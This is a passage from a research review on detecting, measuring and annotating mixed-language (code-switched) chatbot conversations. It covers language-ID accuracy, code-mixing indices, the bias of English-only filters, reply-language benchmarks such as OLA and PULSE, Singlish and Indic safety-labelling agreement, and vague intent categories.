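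Whether a detector recognises romanised text depends on its training data. Neither of those detectors was trained on Indian languages in Latin letters, so both would have had to label the fever messages as some other language. The individual words are also ambiguous, since "do" is an English verb as well as the Hindi for "two", and "mein" means "in" in romanised Hindi and "my" in German. Detection can still work when the possible languages are few and known, which isn't the case for a global chat log. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (2025), a survey of research on mixed text, cites a classifier that reached 90% accuracy on Roman Urdu, Hindi, Saraiki, Bengali and English.

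Published accuracy figures often come from clean text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested eight language detectors and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall into one score out of 100. GlotLID scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences, counting only languages it covers. On the volunteers' web text it scored 68.6, and no detector reached 80. The two tests cover different sets of languages, so this large gap isn't purely due to messy text. LLMs did not solve the problem either. On a smaller combined sample, GPT-5, since superseded, scored slightly below GlotLID for 76 widely supported languages (91.8 against 93.5) and far below it for African ones (66.6 against 90.6).

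### Detecting two languages at once

Burchell and colleagues tried to fix this by letting a detector return every language with a probability above 0.3, though English at 0.27 in the example above would still go unreported. In a Turkish-English test set where nearly every sentence contained both languages, one detector found Turkish in 95% of the sentences that had it and English in 3%. A second model, which scored each language independently, found English in 21%. Across six pairs of languages, no model identified the exact set of languages in more than about 15% of the mixed sentences. The languages the models reported were nearly always correct, but they mostly missed the second language.

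Detection has improved a good deal since then. A method called MaskLID identifies the main language of a sentence, removes the words that fit it, and runs the detector again on what remains. Radoła and colleagues found that it relies on scores for single words, which are poor, and that its first pass removes too much, leaving fragments too short to identify. They retrained the detector on isolated words as well as sentences. They also replaced the repeated passes with a single calculation that assigns every word to a language at once, choosing the assignment with the highest total score after subtracting a penalty for each extra language. The share of mixed texts with exactly the right set of languages rose from 0.30 to 0.54.

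That is still only about half, and the improved system makes more errors on text in one language, where it was right 88% of the time. Suppose a log has 1,000 messages, of which 50 are mixed. At these rates the system would get 27 of the mixed ones right and about 114 of the other 950 wrong. The correct language was almost always among those it reported, so most of the 114 errors would be reports of a second language that isn't there. An analyst would find more false mixtures than real ones. A more cautious setting reduces the false results to about 38, but the system then gets only 21 of the 50 mixed messages right. These rates come from texts of at least 20 characters, and many chat messages are shorter.

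Speech has a similar problem. Mitsumori, Wiesner and colleagues (2026) report in *Code-Switching Spoken Language Identification as Multi-Label Set Prediction* that mixed-language utterances pass filters meant to keep only single-language speech, and that no single threshold separates the two.

### Measuring how mixed a text is

A yes-or-no label treats one English word in a Hindi paragraph the same as an even split. The code-mixing index gives a degree instead, and Gambäck and Das (2016) use it to compare whole collections of text in *Comparing the Level of Code-Switching in Corpora*:

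code-mixing index = 100 × (1 − words in the dominant language / words that belong to some language)

The index is 0 for text in one language and 50 for an even split between two. The second fever message, "Doctor ne azithromycin di hai, what does it actually do?", has ten words, but "azithromycin" is a name that belongs to no particular language, which leaves nine. If the borrowed word "doctor" counts as Hindi, there are four Hindi words and five English ones, and the index is 100 × (1 − 5/9), or 44. If "doctor" counts as English, the split is three to six, and the index falls by a quarter, to 33.

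The code-mixing index ignores where the switches fall. "Mujhe bukhar hai, please help me" ("I have a fever, please help me") has three Hindi words followed by three English ones. "Mera throat bahut sore hai, please" ("My throat is very sore, please") alternates at every word. Both score 50, although the first switches once and the second five times. A companion measure, the I-index, is the share of steps from one word to the next at which the language changes, which is 0.2 for the first sentence and 1 for the second. *Complexity Metric for Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2017) adds that the code-mixing index ignores the number of languages, and proposes a replacement that accounts for both. None of these metrics measures how hard a text is to read. *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (2021) had three people score Hindi-English sentences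 for mixing and for readability, and found no metric that measured readability independently.

The choice of unit matters even more for chatbot logs. If a user writes one message entirely in Hindi and the next, equally long, entirely in English, each message scores 0 but the two together score 50. Averaging the message scores would show no mixing.

### Four languages and a chatbot

People may well switch this way when they type to a chatbot. Bush and colleagues studied 42 students at the universities of Curaçao and Aruba, Caribbean islands where most people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole (Papiamentu on Curaçao, Papiamento on Aruba). Each student had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, the first about university life and the second about local food and culture. The students knew they could answer in any language. The chatbot opened both conversations in English and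 was instructed to reply in the language of the student's latest message. Another 20 students, from an international medical school on Curaçao, formed a comparison group.

The researchers rejected the usual language detectors because one common tool doesn't include the creole Papiamentu/Papiamento and GlotLID doesn't report several languages within one message. Instead, GPT-5.4-mini labelled each message with its dominant language and any others present, and the researchers reviewed the labels and corrected errors. They counted a switch whenever the dominant language changed from one of a student's messages to the next. At first they tried to label Papiamentu and Papiamento separately, but the two differ mainly in spelling and many messages were too short to tell them apart, so they merged the labels.

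Only 13 of 479 messages, under 3%, mixed languages within a single message. Students more often switched languages between messages, and between 28% and 67% of them did so at least once, depending on the topic and the chatbot model. English dominated both conversations, but the average share of messages in the creole or Spanish rose from 15% in the university conversation to 24% in the one about food and culture. In the comparison group, the share in English fell from 99% to 87% as Urdu, Punjabi, Spanish and other languages appeared.

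The evidence that topic caused the shift is suggestive at best. Across all 42 students, the rise from 15% to 24% was not statistically significant. It came almost entirely from the 18 who talked to GPT-5.5 (3% to 22%), while the 24 who talked to Llama 4 Maverick stayed at about 24%. The researchers had not assigned the models at random. The cultural conversation always came second, so some students may have learned by then that the chatbot would switch from English when they did. The English opening probably raised the share of English throughout. Of the 64 people who began the study, 22 did not finish it.

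Most of the students said they mainly spoke the creole with family (74%) and friends (83%), but two thirds named English as their usual language with AI. Anyone judging only by the language labels on their conversations would take them for a largely English-speaking group.

### What an English-only filter removes

Many analyses of chatbot use keep only conversations tagged English. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) first excluded the 54% of WildChat's 1,039,785 transcripts that were not tagged English, leaving 478,498. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), which compares conversations between people with ChatGPT conversations, also kept only English. The reasons are usually practical. Mireshghallah and colleagues relied on tools trained on English, and *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), a study of Bing Copilot, needed conversations that its human judges could read.

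*Speaking the Right Language* labelled each turn with a detector called langdetect and kept a conversation if English was the most frequent language or tied for first place. Under this rule, detection errors can keep a conversation that would otherwise be dropped, as the three fever messages show. The first message is Hindi, the second is slightly more English than Hindi, and the third, "ok thanks, ab thoda relief hai", has three words of each. If a good detector labels the first and third messages Hindi and the second English, the conversation is dropped by two to one. If a poor detector mistakes the first and third for two different languages, say Indonesian and Estonian, English ties for first place and the conversation stays in.

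The table shows what an English-only filter probably does with some of the hard cases.

| Conversation | Probable tag | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English with a few Hindi words | English | Kept, with the Hindi uncounted |
| Romanised Hindi with a few English words | Hindi, or an unrelated language | Dropped |
| Singlish or Nigerian Pidgin | English | Kept as ordinary English |
| Portuguese question under a long block of code | English | Kept as English |
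| English question about a pasted French letter | French | Dropped |
| Very short or oddly spelled English | Sometimes another language | Sometimes dropped |

The row on Nigerian Pidgin has some direct support. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used a language detector to remove stray English from their data in other languages, but had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Irish, Scottish Gaelic, Shona and Southern Sotho because it wrongly flagged too many of their lines as English. An "English" sample can therefore include speakers of these languages without identifying them. A developer who finds that a chatbot serves English speakers well would not know that some of them were writing Pidgin, or whether it served those users worse.

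Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite earlier work in which language detectors did worse on social media posts and non-standard varieties, even within English, so people who write standard English are the least likely to be wrongly excluded. Errors on mixed text also vary by language pair. When Radoła and colleagues ran MaskLID with their retrained detector, it assigned no language to 8% of the words in Indonesian-English text, 22% in Hindi-English and 33% in Nepali-English.

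An English-only filter also changes what people appear to use chatbots for. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that in India, 88.6% of conversations in which users asked for a task were in English, compared with 68.7% of those in which users expressed themselves. The filter would therefore reduce the number of expressive conversations relative to task requests by about 22%. Most of the gap arises because people prefer to discuss some topics in other languages. Within a single topic, the median difference was under one percentage point.

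These percentages come from langdetect, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used only to separate English from everything else because it misassigns romanised and mixed text. Even that division is doubtful for the shortest conversations. Among casual greetings in Nigeria, langdetect labelled only 51% of the expressive conversations as English, compared with 90% of the others. Some of the remaining expressive conversations were surely in Yoruba, Hausa or Pidgin, but others may have been English greetings too short for langdetect to identify. Researchers who filter by language could check by reading a random sample of what they discarded from each country, with help from people who speak the languages used there.

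## Judging replies and harm in mixed-language conversations

An annotator labelling a mixed-language conversation, such as the one with the three fever messages, has to identify the language and also judge whether the replies helped, whether they were in a language the user wanted, and whether they contained anything harmful.

### What an annotator has to know

Judging the fever conversation requires someone who speaks Hindi and English and can read Hindi in Latin letters. Fluency in both languages may not be enough where people speak a mixed variety of their own. In Singlish, "kena scold" means "got scolded", and "sabo" can mean anything from a friendly prank to real sabotage. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists both in a glossary for labelling harmful text in Singlish.

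Slang matters most when an annotator is looking for harm. "Jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro) looks like a threat of suicide, but Chua and colleagues describe it as a common way to express frustration. An annotator from Ohio would probably flag it, while one from Singapore probably wouldn't, but would still have to consider whether this user meant it. Labels also depend on local rules. In the Singapore codebook, abuse aimed at someone's sexuality counts as an insult rather than hate, because the constitution and employment guidelines that the codebook draws on do not list sexuality as a protected trait.

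Switching languages can itself carry meaning. Bush and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that people switch to pick out an addressee, add emphasis or show an attitude. In their own study with Caribbean students, one student wrote in Dutch, got a reply mostly in the local creole, and answered in English, "I didn't understand the question." An annotator who reads only English would see a confused student and miss that the chatbot had failed to follow the student's Dutch.

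The reason someone switched languages is much harder to label. Bush and colleagues had an LLM sort every switch by its trigger, and two reviewers who checked the results agreed well (kappa 0.82). No switch was labelled "unexplained". But one category was "the chatbot asked a new question", and the chatbot asked a question in every published example. Almost any switch could fit that category, so the high kappa is weak evidence that the questions caused the switches.

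### Bilingual annotators, translations and language models

The obvious solution is to recruit annotators who speak both languages, but there are rarely enough of them. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) had 18 bilingual annotators for 12 South Asian languages, an average of one and a half per language. With so few, one strict annotator can make the results for a whole language look worse. Bilingual annotators also vary widely in ability. Someone with basic Hindi can tell that the user has a fever, but might miss a dangerous mistake in a Hindi reply about antibiotics.

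Having annotators read translations gets around the shortage but hides the switching between languages. "Mujhe bukhar hai, please help me" becomes "I have a fever, please help me", and the annotator can't see that the user turned to English for the request. Translation can also remove the rudeness that a safety annotator is looking for. In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate an LLM's translations of rude Singlish. The Tamil versions often had the right meaning but softened the insults or replaced them with polite forms. Translation is probably good enough for labelling topics, which is how Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used it, but it is riskier for judging tone.

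LLM annotators read many languages, cost little and can take a long glossary in their instructions. But researchers need fluent people to check the labels, so the shortage of such people still limits checking. LLMs also apply a mistake in the codebook thousands of times, whereas a Singaporean annotator might have objected to it.

### Which language should the reply be in?

Researchers disagree about the rule for labelling whether a chatbot replied in the right language. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, found that users stated which language they wanted in only 45 of 335 mixed Korean-English conversations from WildChat. They built a benchmark to test whether models can infer this preference.

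In the benchmark's simple queries, a sentence in one language contains nouns from the other, as in "How long does a 감기 usually last?" (감기 means "cold"). The expected reply is in the matrix language, the one that supplies the grammar, which here is English. In the complex queries, the instruction is in one language and the text it refers to is in another. The reply should be in the language of the instruction when the user asks for an explanation or summary, and in the language of the text when the user asks to have it edited or continued. The tenant who pastes a French letter and asks "what does he want?" should get a reply in English, but a request to correct the letter should get one in French.

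Six annotators, three native speakers of Korean and three of English, checked these expectations. They imagined having written each query and chose "English", "Korean" or "either" for the reply. They also rated how much a reply in the wrong language would bother them. For over 92% of the simple queries, such a reply would have led them at least to specify the language next time.

Oh and colleagues kept a query if at least two annotators agreed on the language. This threshold is low, since a two-to-one split was enough if three people saw each query. From 299 starting prompts, they kept 279 queries with Korean grammar and 258 with English grammar. If they made both versions of every prompt, the annotators failed to agree on about 7% of the Korean-grammar queries and 14% of the English-grammar ones. The researchers had already turned writing tasks into questions, because annotators in a pilot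 disagreed depending on whether a word such as "essay" was in Korean or English. These choices make the benchmark cleaner, but they remove many of the cases where the right language is most in doubt.

The five models in the test, which date from 2025 or earlier, replied in the expected language to between 61% and 86% of the simple queries and between 58% and 68% of the complex ones. On simple queries, they were nearly always right when the expected language was Korean. When it was English, Gemini 3 Pro was right 22% of the time, GPT-5.1 24% and Qwen 2.5, the best of the five, 75%. All five were almost perfect when the query named the language, so they were able to reply in English. They tended to choose a language based on superficial features of the query, such as the proportion of Korean characters and the language of the last word.

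Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to the rule itself in *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, arguing that the right language depends on the user. Their benchmark, PULSE, adds an invented chat history that hints at how well the user knows each language. Under its rule, users with limited or working knowledge of their second language should get a reply built on the grammar of their first, and only fully bilingual users should get one in the matrix language of the query. PULSE reuses queries from OLA, so the same English reply to the same query can be right in one benchmark and wrong in the other. The newer GPT-5.6 Terra chose a suitable language by PULSE's standard 63% of the time when it had to work out the user's background, and 78% when the researchers supplied it.

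The second fever message, "Doctor ne azithromycin di hai, what does it actually do?", shows how much depends on the rule.

| Rule | Language of the reply |
|---|---|
| Most words | English |
| Grammar of the sentence | Unclear, because each half has its own |
| Language of the instruction | English, because the question is in English |
| User's stronger language | Probably Hindi, unless the user is fully bilingual |

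None of these rules covers which script the reply should use. A user who types Hindi in Latin letters may not want a reply in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi.

Jang and colleagues also had two linguists independently label the form of 100 replies, such as "Korean grammar with English words", and the linguists agreed on 95 of them (kappa 0.93). The researchers then asked 25 Korean-English bilinguals to pick suitable replies for particular users and queries. Only 70.6% of the 1,948 choices fitted PULSE's rule, and random picks would have fitted it about half the time if the options were the four main forms. So people can agree almost perfectly on what language a reply is in but still disagree about what language it should be in. All 25 bilinguals had Korean as their first language, so they were partly guessing what English speakers would want.

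### Mixed replies and language confusion

A reply that mixes languages is often normal. "Azithromycin ek antibiotic hai jo bacteria ko maarti hai" (azithromycin is an antibiotic that kills bacteria) contains English words that many Hindi speakers would use. Language confusion, by contrast, occurs when a model switches to a language that neither the user nor the task calls for. In examples from Oh and colleagues, GPT-5.1 began an answer in English and continued it in Korean, OLMo 3.1 put Russian letters into the word for "colonialism" in a Korean sentence, and Qwen 2.5 ended a Korean answer in garbled Chinese.

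To score a reply, Oh and colleagues ran a language detector on each sentence and took the majority language. They did not count names and technical terms carried over from the query as errors. This is a sensible way to tolerate normal mixing, but a reply can pass even if its last third is in the wrong language. They therefore counted intrusions from unrelated languages separately. In replies to queries with Korean grammar, these averaged 5.4% for whole sentences and 2.5% for stray characters. The counts probably understate the problem because they leave out Chinese, whose characters sometimes appear in Korean writing.

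A codebook can help annotators by having them check whether a foreign word has a reason to be in the reply. The user may have used it first, or it may have no good equivalent. Jang and colleagues give the example of "imo", a Korean word for "auntie", which a reply to an English speaker should keep and explain in English. Some cases will still be borderline. For example, Oh and colleagues criticise replies that keep giving terms in both languages, but someone learning Korean might like that.

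The user's next message doesn't reliably show whether a reply was in the wrong language. One student in the study by Bush and colleagues wrote in English, got a reply in Dutch, and carried on in Dutch. Another wrote in Papiamentu, got a reply in Spanish, and answered "Speak Papiamentu!" An annotator who looked for complaints would find only the second mismatch.

Controlled experiments give better evidence of which kinds of mixing feel natural. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs*, Geckt, Fricke and Wintner (2025) had Spanish-English bilinguals in the United States play a game with a chatbot based on GPT-4. In the game, one player guides the other along a route on a map. They recruited 50 people for each way of mixing the languages.

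In the first experiment, a chatbot that switched language at random lowered enjoyment from 83.6 to 70.0 out of 100 and made communication seem harder. A chatbot that always answered in the language the player had not just used had no detectable effect on either. Under OLA, such replies would usually count as errors, and its annotators said they would mind them. Geckt and colleagues suggest that the players may have taken this as a courtesy, with each side using the other's language. Such replies also matter less in a game than in answer to a medical question, and an experiment with this many players could miss a modest effect.

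The second experiment put English nouns into Spanish sentences. The Spanish word for "fork" is masculine ("el tenedor") and the word for "spoon" is feminine ("la cuchara"), but bilinguals often use the masculine "el" before any English noun.

| Chatbot's Spanish | Example | Enjoyment (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No English nouns | el tenedor, la cuchara | 86.0 |
| "El" before nouns that are feminine in Spanish | el spoon | 84.1 |
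| Gender as in Spanish | el fork, la spoon | 77.9 |
| "La" before nouns that are masculine in Spanish | la fork | 74.7 |

The last two versions were significantly less enjoyable than plain Spanish, but "el spoon" was not. Players also followed the route more accurately with "el spoon" than with plain Spanish. An annotator who knew only textbook Spanish would mark "el spoon" as a mistake and "la spoon" as correct, the opposite of what these players preferred. Part of the difference may come from the amount of mixing, since the version with Spanish genders put both masculine and feminine nouns into English. The players were also rating a whole session, so it is unclear whether annotators reading single replies would share their preferences.

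### Harm labels for Singlish

Safety labels are harder to assign because the annotator has to judge how serious a phrase is as well as what it means. Chua and colleagues built a safety benchmark called RabakBench ("rabak" is Singlish for "extreme") from 1,341 Singlish texts. Some were forum comments, some were comments reworded as requests to a chatbot, and others were hard cases written by LLMs. Each text could receive any combination of six labels (hateful, insults, sexual, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct) or none.

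Six trained experts who were fluent in Singlish labelled 50 texts, and six LLMs labelled the same texts. The researchers then used a statistical test for replacing annotators with models to find the LLMs that agreed with the panel about as well as its own members did. They chose Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose kappas against the experts' consensus were 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68. These three models then labelled all 1,341 texts by majority vote. Another LLM translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and the researchers copied the original labels to the translations, which produced 5,364 labelled texts.

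Fifty texts are enough to reject a model that can't read Singlish, but not to rank good ones. If unsafe texts were as common among the 50 as in the full set, a kappa of 0.70 for "safe or unsafe" would have a 95% interval from a little under 0.5 to over 0.9. If the kappas pool all six labels, there are 300 decisions, and the interval could be as narrow as 0.6 to 0.8. A kappa of 0.72 does not differ meaningfully from 0.68 in either case. A label that applies to one text in 20 would appear only two or three times, which is too few to measure how well a model applies it. The kappas compare each model with the consensus, so they don't measure how well the six experts agreed with one another.

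Chua and colleagues criticise moderation tools for treating "jump down MRT track" as self-harm, but their own prompt for the LLM labellers gives "Fail exams again confirm jump down MRT track" as an example of suicidal thoughts. The three LLMs probably followed the example, in which case a tool that classified the phrase as frustration would score lower. The same prompt classes swearing about hot weather as misconduct, which counts as unsafe.

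With such a broad definition, 76.6% of the benchmark's texts are unsafe. A tool that labelled every text unsafe would have 77% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 score of about 87. The best of the 13 moderation tools that Chua and colleagues tested had an average F1 score of 82.

### Agreement on translations

Annotators first chose model translations of 20 Singlish sentences for each language, to guide the LLM that translated RabakBench. They did this in three rounds, and Ge and colleagues measured how much the annotators' choices overlapped (1 minus the Jaccard distance).

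| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted choice | Any of three LLM translations, or the annotator's own | Up to two from a shortlist | One finalist |
| Chinese | 30.8% | 59.8% | 67.0% |
| Tamil | 46.9% | 53.4% | 60.0% |
| Malay | 25.1% | 39.4% | 54.5% |

The increase is weaker evidence of a consistent set of translations than Ge and colleagues take it to be, because the number of options was falling at the same time. In the second round, a Malay sentence had about four candidates, two from LLMs and on average 2.2 from annotators. Two random picks out of four overlap by 39% on average. In the last round, annotators chose between two finalists, so random choices would have overlapped by 50%. The Malay annotators reached 39.4% and then 54.5%, so guessing would have produced most of the rise between those rounds. The Chinese figure of 67% is better evidence of real agreement.

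Some of the convergence may be real even in Malay. Annotators had added colloquial spellings that suited the tone of Singlish, and only two of the 20 final translations came from an LLM, so the later options were probably better. If the last two options were both good, the annotators could have split evenly between them without any loss of quality.

Other people's ratings of the translations didn't follow the overlap between annotators. The Malay annotators had agreed least, but their chosen translations averaged 4.08 on a scale of 1 to 5. The Tamil annotators had started with the highest overlap, but their chosen translations averaged 3.30. These ratings are rough because only two people rated each of these languages. Ge and colleagues also say that the public-sector volunteers who chose the translations were stricter about offensive content than the university students who rated them. A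 better test would have new annotators rate the favourites from the first round and the final choices without knowing which were which.

Translation quality also affects the harm labels. The LLM's Tamil translations averaged only 2.49, and if a translation has lost the original's insult, the label carried over from the Singlish may be wrong. Wrong labels can't explain the largest failures, though. WildGuard, one of the moderation tools, scored 79 on Singlish and 2 on Tamil, while Qwen3Guard scored 83 on the same Tamil texts. For smaller differences between languages, fluent annotators would need to relabel the translations before anyone could tell how much is due to the tools and how much to the labels.

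### An "ambiguous" label in 12 languages

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri took 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and health, and had native speakers translate them from English into 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Ten models answered them, producing 60,000 replies. GPT-4o, the LLM judge, labelled each reply SAFE, UNSAFE, REFUSAL or AMBIGUOUS. Eighteen bilingual annotators then labelled 3,000 of the replies with the same four labels.

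The kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators was 0.64, or 0.67 when weighted for near misses. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that many of the disagreements were about borderline replies. They also mention an agreement of 0.67 among annotators but don't break it down, so it is hard to say how well people agreed with one another.

For the weighting, the researchers ordered the labels UNSAFE, AMBIGUOUS, REFUSAL, SAFE, so a mix-up between REFUSAL and SAFE counts as a small disagreement. The definitions of these two labels overlap, because SAFE includes "an appropriate refusal". In the published examples, GPT-4o applied SAFE to a reply that condemned arson and declined to encourage it, but REFUSAL to a reply that refused to teach shoplifting. Some of the increase in agreement under weighting may therefore come from this overlap rather than from borderline replies. The strongest weighting raised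 kappa for misinformation from 0.59 to 0.71 but lowered it for hate speech from 0.66 to 0.61.

The AMBIGUOUS label has two meanings. It is defined as the label for vague, contradictory or incomplete replies, but under the guidelines annotators should also use it when they are unsure. An annotator with weak Odia could therefore label a clear Odia reply AMBIGUOUS. The guidelines also require UNSAFE for a reply that feels "60/40 unsafe", so two careful people with the same doubt could follow different instructions. Separate fields for the reply and the annotator's confidence would avoid this.

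Odia has some of the highest rates of AMBIGUOUS labels, including 53.8% for one small model, Qwen 1.5. The model may write vague Odia. The researchers also cut off every reply at 200 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The same sentence often takes more tokens in Indian scripts than in English, so some replies may have been labelled AMBIGUOUS only because they were incomplete.

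Label noise also affects the study's main result, that a model's replies to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. If all 12 replies were equally safe and GPT-4o gave its usual label 84% of the time, independently in each language, all 12 labels would match in only about 12% of cases (0.84¹²). A kappa of 0.64 is consistent with that much noise. Models surely behave differently across languages, but exact agreement on 12 labels is a poor measure of how much.

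### Separating the effect of mixing

Low agreement on mixed-language conversations doesn't show that mixing languages itself makes them harder to judge. People may mix more when they talk about family or food, and those topics may be harder to label in any language. Besides words from several languages, Singlish has its own grammar and slang, and any difficulty may come from those instead. The annotators may also be few or only half fluent, which would lower agreement even if the conversations were easy to judge.

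To separate these effects, researchers would need the same conversations in three versions, for example all Hindi, all English and mixed. Bilingual writers should produce the mixed version, because randomly swapped words could be hard to read in ways that normal mixing isn't. Annotators equally good at both languages would each see one randomly assigned version of a conversation. If agreement were lower only for the mixed version, mixing would be the likely cause. If it were lower for the Hindi version too, a shortage of good Hindi annotators would be a more plausible explanation. A dialect would need its own comparison, such as Singlish with and without its Malay and Hokkien words.

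By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in agreement from 85% to 80% would take about 900 conversations per version, each labelled by two annotators. Comparing versions of the same conversation would reduce that number somewhat.

None of these studies isolates the effect. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri kept the content the same across languages but did not mix any. Chua and colleagues have parallel texts, but people labelled only a few of the Singlish ones for harm. Geckt and colleagues varied the mixing while keeping the task the same, but they measured how users felt and performed, not whether annotators agreed. Oh and colleagues come closest to the right material, because they made their mixed queries from parallel Korean and English sentences. However, their annotators labelled only the mixed versions, so people would still need to judge replies to the Korean, English and mixed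 versions.

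## Categories with blurred boundaries

Annotators also disagree about conversations in a single language that they read well. For *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), two trained research assistants sorted 1,600 first sessions on a chatbot platform by what the user wanted. They agreed well (kappa 0.84), and most of their disagreements were about opening messages that were brief, ambiguous or had more than one purpose. Calling all such messages "fuzzy" groups together at least four different problems, and the remedy for one may not help with another.

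### Four kinds of blur

A category is vague when it has no sharp cut-off. The standard example in philosophy is a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Annotators face the same problem when they mark conversations in which the user is distressed. "I can't stop crying" belongs and "ugh, Mondays" doesn't, but "I've been dreading work lately" is a borderline case. An annotator could know everything about that user's week and still hesitate over the word "distressed". This differs from missing information, as when an annotator can't tell whether the user or the user's child has a fever, which a single question to the user would settle.

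Vague categories call for a graded scale or a "borderline" mark. For *What are They Thinking?* (2026), four annotators judged whether 397 texts expressed ambition and whether 500 expressed envy, and marked the uncertain ones as borderline. Fleiss' kappa was 0.75 for both concepts. An analyst can use such marks to see how many labels are doubtful. But the borderline category is also vague, because annotators differ in how much doubt they need before they use it.

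Overlap occurs when two labels both clearly apply. "Can I drink alcohol with azithromycin?" is both a health question and a request for a specific fact. A scale doesn't help here, because neither label is in doubt. Annotators need either permission to assign both labels or a rule about which takes priority. OpenAI's topic codebook allows only one label, and its examples put similar requests under different topics. In the copy that the GitHub user cipherself (2025) posted as *openai-classifier-prompts*, "what should I do for my 10th anniversary?" counts as relationships and personal reflection, which is in the broad group Self-Expression, but a request in Spanish for anniversary gift ideas counts as creative ideation, which is in Practical Guidance.

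Underspecification means that the codebook has no rule for a case. If a user pastes a friend's tearful message and asks how to reply, an instruction to mark "distress" leaves unclear whether the friend's distress counts or only the user's. Unlike the other three problems, this one can be fixed for every later annotator by adding one sentence to the codebook.

Mixture over time occurs when the right label changes between turns. In the fever conversation, each message may be easy to label even though the conversation as a whole isn't. The remedy is to label messages or stretches of conversation separately and report them that way.

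A message can be an atypical example of a category and still clearly belong to it. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch in the 1970s, people rated a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, although a penguin is certainly a bird. Similarly, "Is turkey bacon halal?" is an atypical cooking question, but OpenAI's codebook lists it under cooking and recipes and has no religion topic where it might otherwise go. An annotator who hesitates over such a message needs more varied examples in the codebook. A "borderline" mark would record doubt where there should be none.

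The pattern of disagreements can help to identify the problem. For *Why2Speak* (2026), two annotators sorted 120 items into five types of intervention in a conversation, such as providing data or correcting a fact, with "none" as a further option. One annotator chose "synthesis and reframing" 16 times and the other 36 times. The most common disagreement, on 13 items, was between that label and "data provision". Kappa was only 0.23 even without the items marked "none", so a missing category doesn't explain the disagreement. The two categories must either overlap or have a vague border, but the counts can't show which. To find out, someone would have to ask the annotators whether the 13 items fit both categories, which would suggest overlap, or were hard to place, which would suggest vagueness.

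### Asking, Doing and Expressing

Several of these problems meet in the best-known scheme for classifying what chatbot users want. Chatterji and colleagues assigned each message in their study to one of three intents, which cipherself's copy of their prompt defines as follows:

- Asking: the user seeks information or advice in order to be better informed or make better decisions, as in "How do I create a budget for this quarter?"
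- Doing: the user wants the chatbot to perform a task whose output comes mainly from the chatbot, such as rewriting an email.
- Expressing: the user is neither asking for information nor requesting a task.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the shares at 49% Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing.

Asking and Doing overlap, and a message's grammar doesn't determine which label fits. The topic codebook includes the example "What should my speech say to Karl at his retirement party?" This is phrased as a question, but the user may want a finished speech. The intent prompt requires one label and has no rule for a message that fits both.

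Expressing is a leftover category that includes confessions of grief as well as messages like "ok thanks" and "Hola". Descriptions of the result tend to leave out the greetings and thanks. OpenAI writes that Expressing usually involves personal reflection, exploration and play. *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, an article from the United Nations University, describes it as "sharing thoughts or feelings without expecting action". A reader would assume that people open up to ChatGPT in the 11% of messages labelled Expressing, but an unknown share of those messages are greetings and thanks.

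Defining the Expressing category by what is left over has one advantage, a built-in order of priority. A message that contains a request can't be Expressing, however much the user also confides.

### Confiding and asking at once

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave up that advantage when they applied the scheme to their donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They defined Expressing as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and moved everything left over into a new category, "Other". Their definition is closer to what readers imagine "Expressing" means, but it overlaps more with Asking. If a student writes, "Exams start Monday and I only ever work near deadlines. Is that bad?", the message is Asking under the original definition but both Asking and Expressing under the new one, and the LLM classifier still had to pick one category.

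The researchers classified every user message separately, with the five previous turns as context, and gave each conversation its most frequent label. If two labels tied, they kept both and divided the conversation between them. To check the results, one of the two researchers took 50 conversations from each country, dropped six of the 200 as ambiguous, and labelled the other 194 without seeing the classifier's output.

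The same conversations served to check a second scheme, which sorts them by purpose into work, coursework and personal.

| | Purpose | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Lowest kappa in any country | 0.76 (Nigeria) | 0.44 (Nigeria) |
| Highest kappa in any country | 0.90 (India) | 0.72 (Brazil) |

The gap in kappa exaggerates how much worse the classifier was at intent than at purpose. The accuracy and kappa figures imply that the agreement expected by chance was about 33% for purpose and 58% for intent. It was higher for intent because conversations are spread less evenly over the intents. If it had been 33% for intent too, the accuracy of 81% would have given a kappa of about 0.72. Even if the classifier had been wrong about all six dropped conversations, its accuracy on intent would have fallen only to about 79%. If a study dropped a larger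 share, the check would cover only the easy cases.

The classifier was least reliable on Expressing. F1 was 0.84 for Asking and 0.77 for Doing, while Expressing had a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.35. About two thirds of the conversations that the classifier labelled Expressing belonged to other categories, according to the researcher. The classifier was more reliable on "Personal", another leftover category, which covers anything that isn't work or coursework. Its main error there was labelling 15 personal conversations as work, often because users wrote about private matters in a businesslike style.

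Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute the low precision to the way people write to chatbots. One of them read 100 conversations per country that the classifier had labelled Expressing, and found that hardly any consisted only of emotion. One user in India gives a long account of a relationship with someone far away, then asks if people there would accept the age difference. A user in Nigeria has paid a large sum to an online seller who has stopped responding, and wants to know what to do. In these cases the request depends on the disclosure, so labelling the conversation either "confiding" or "asking" describes only part of what the user is doing.

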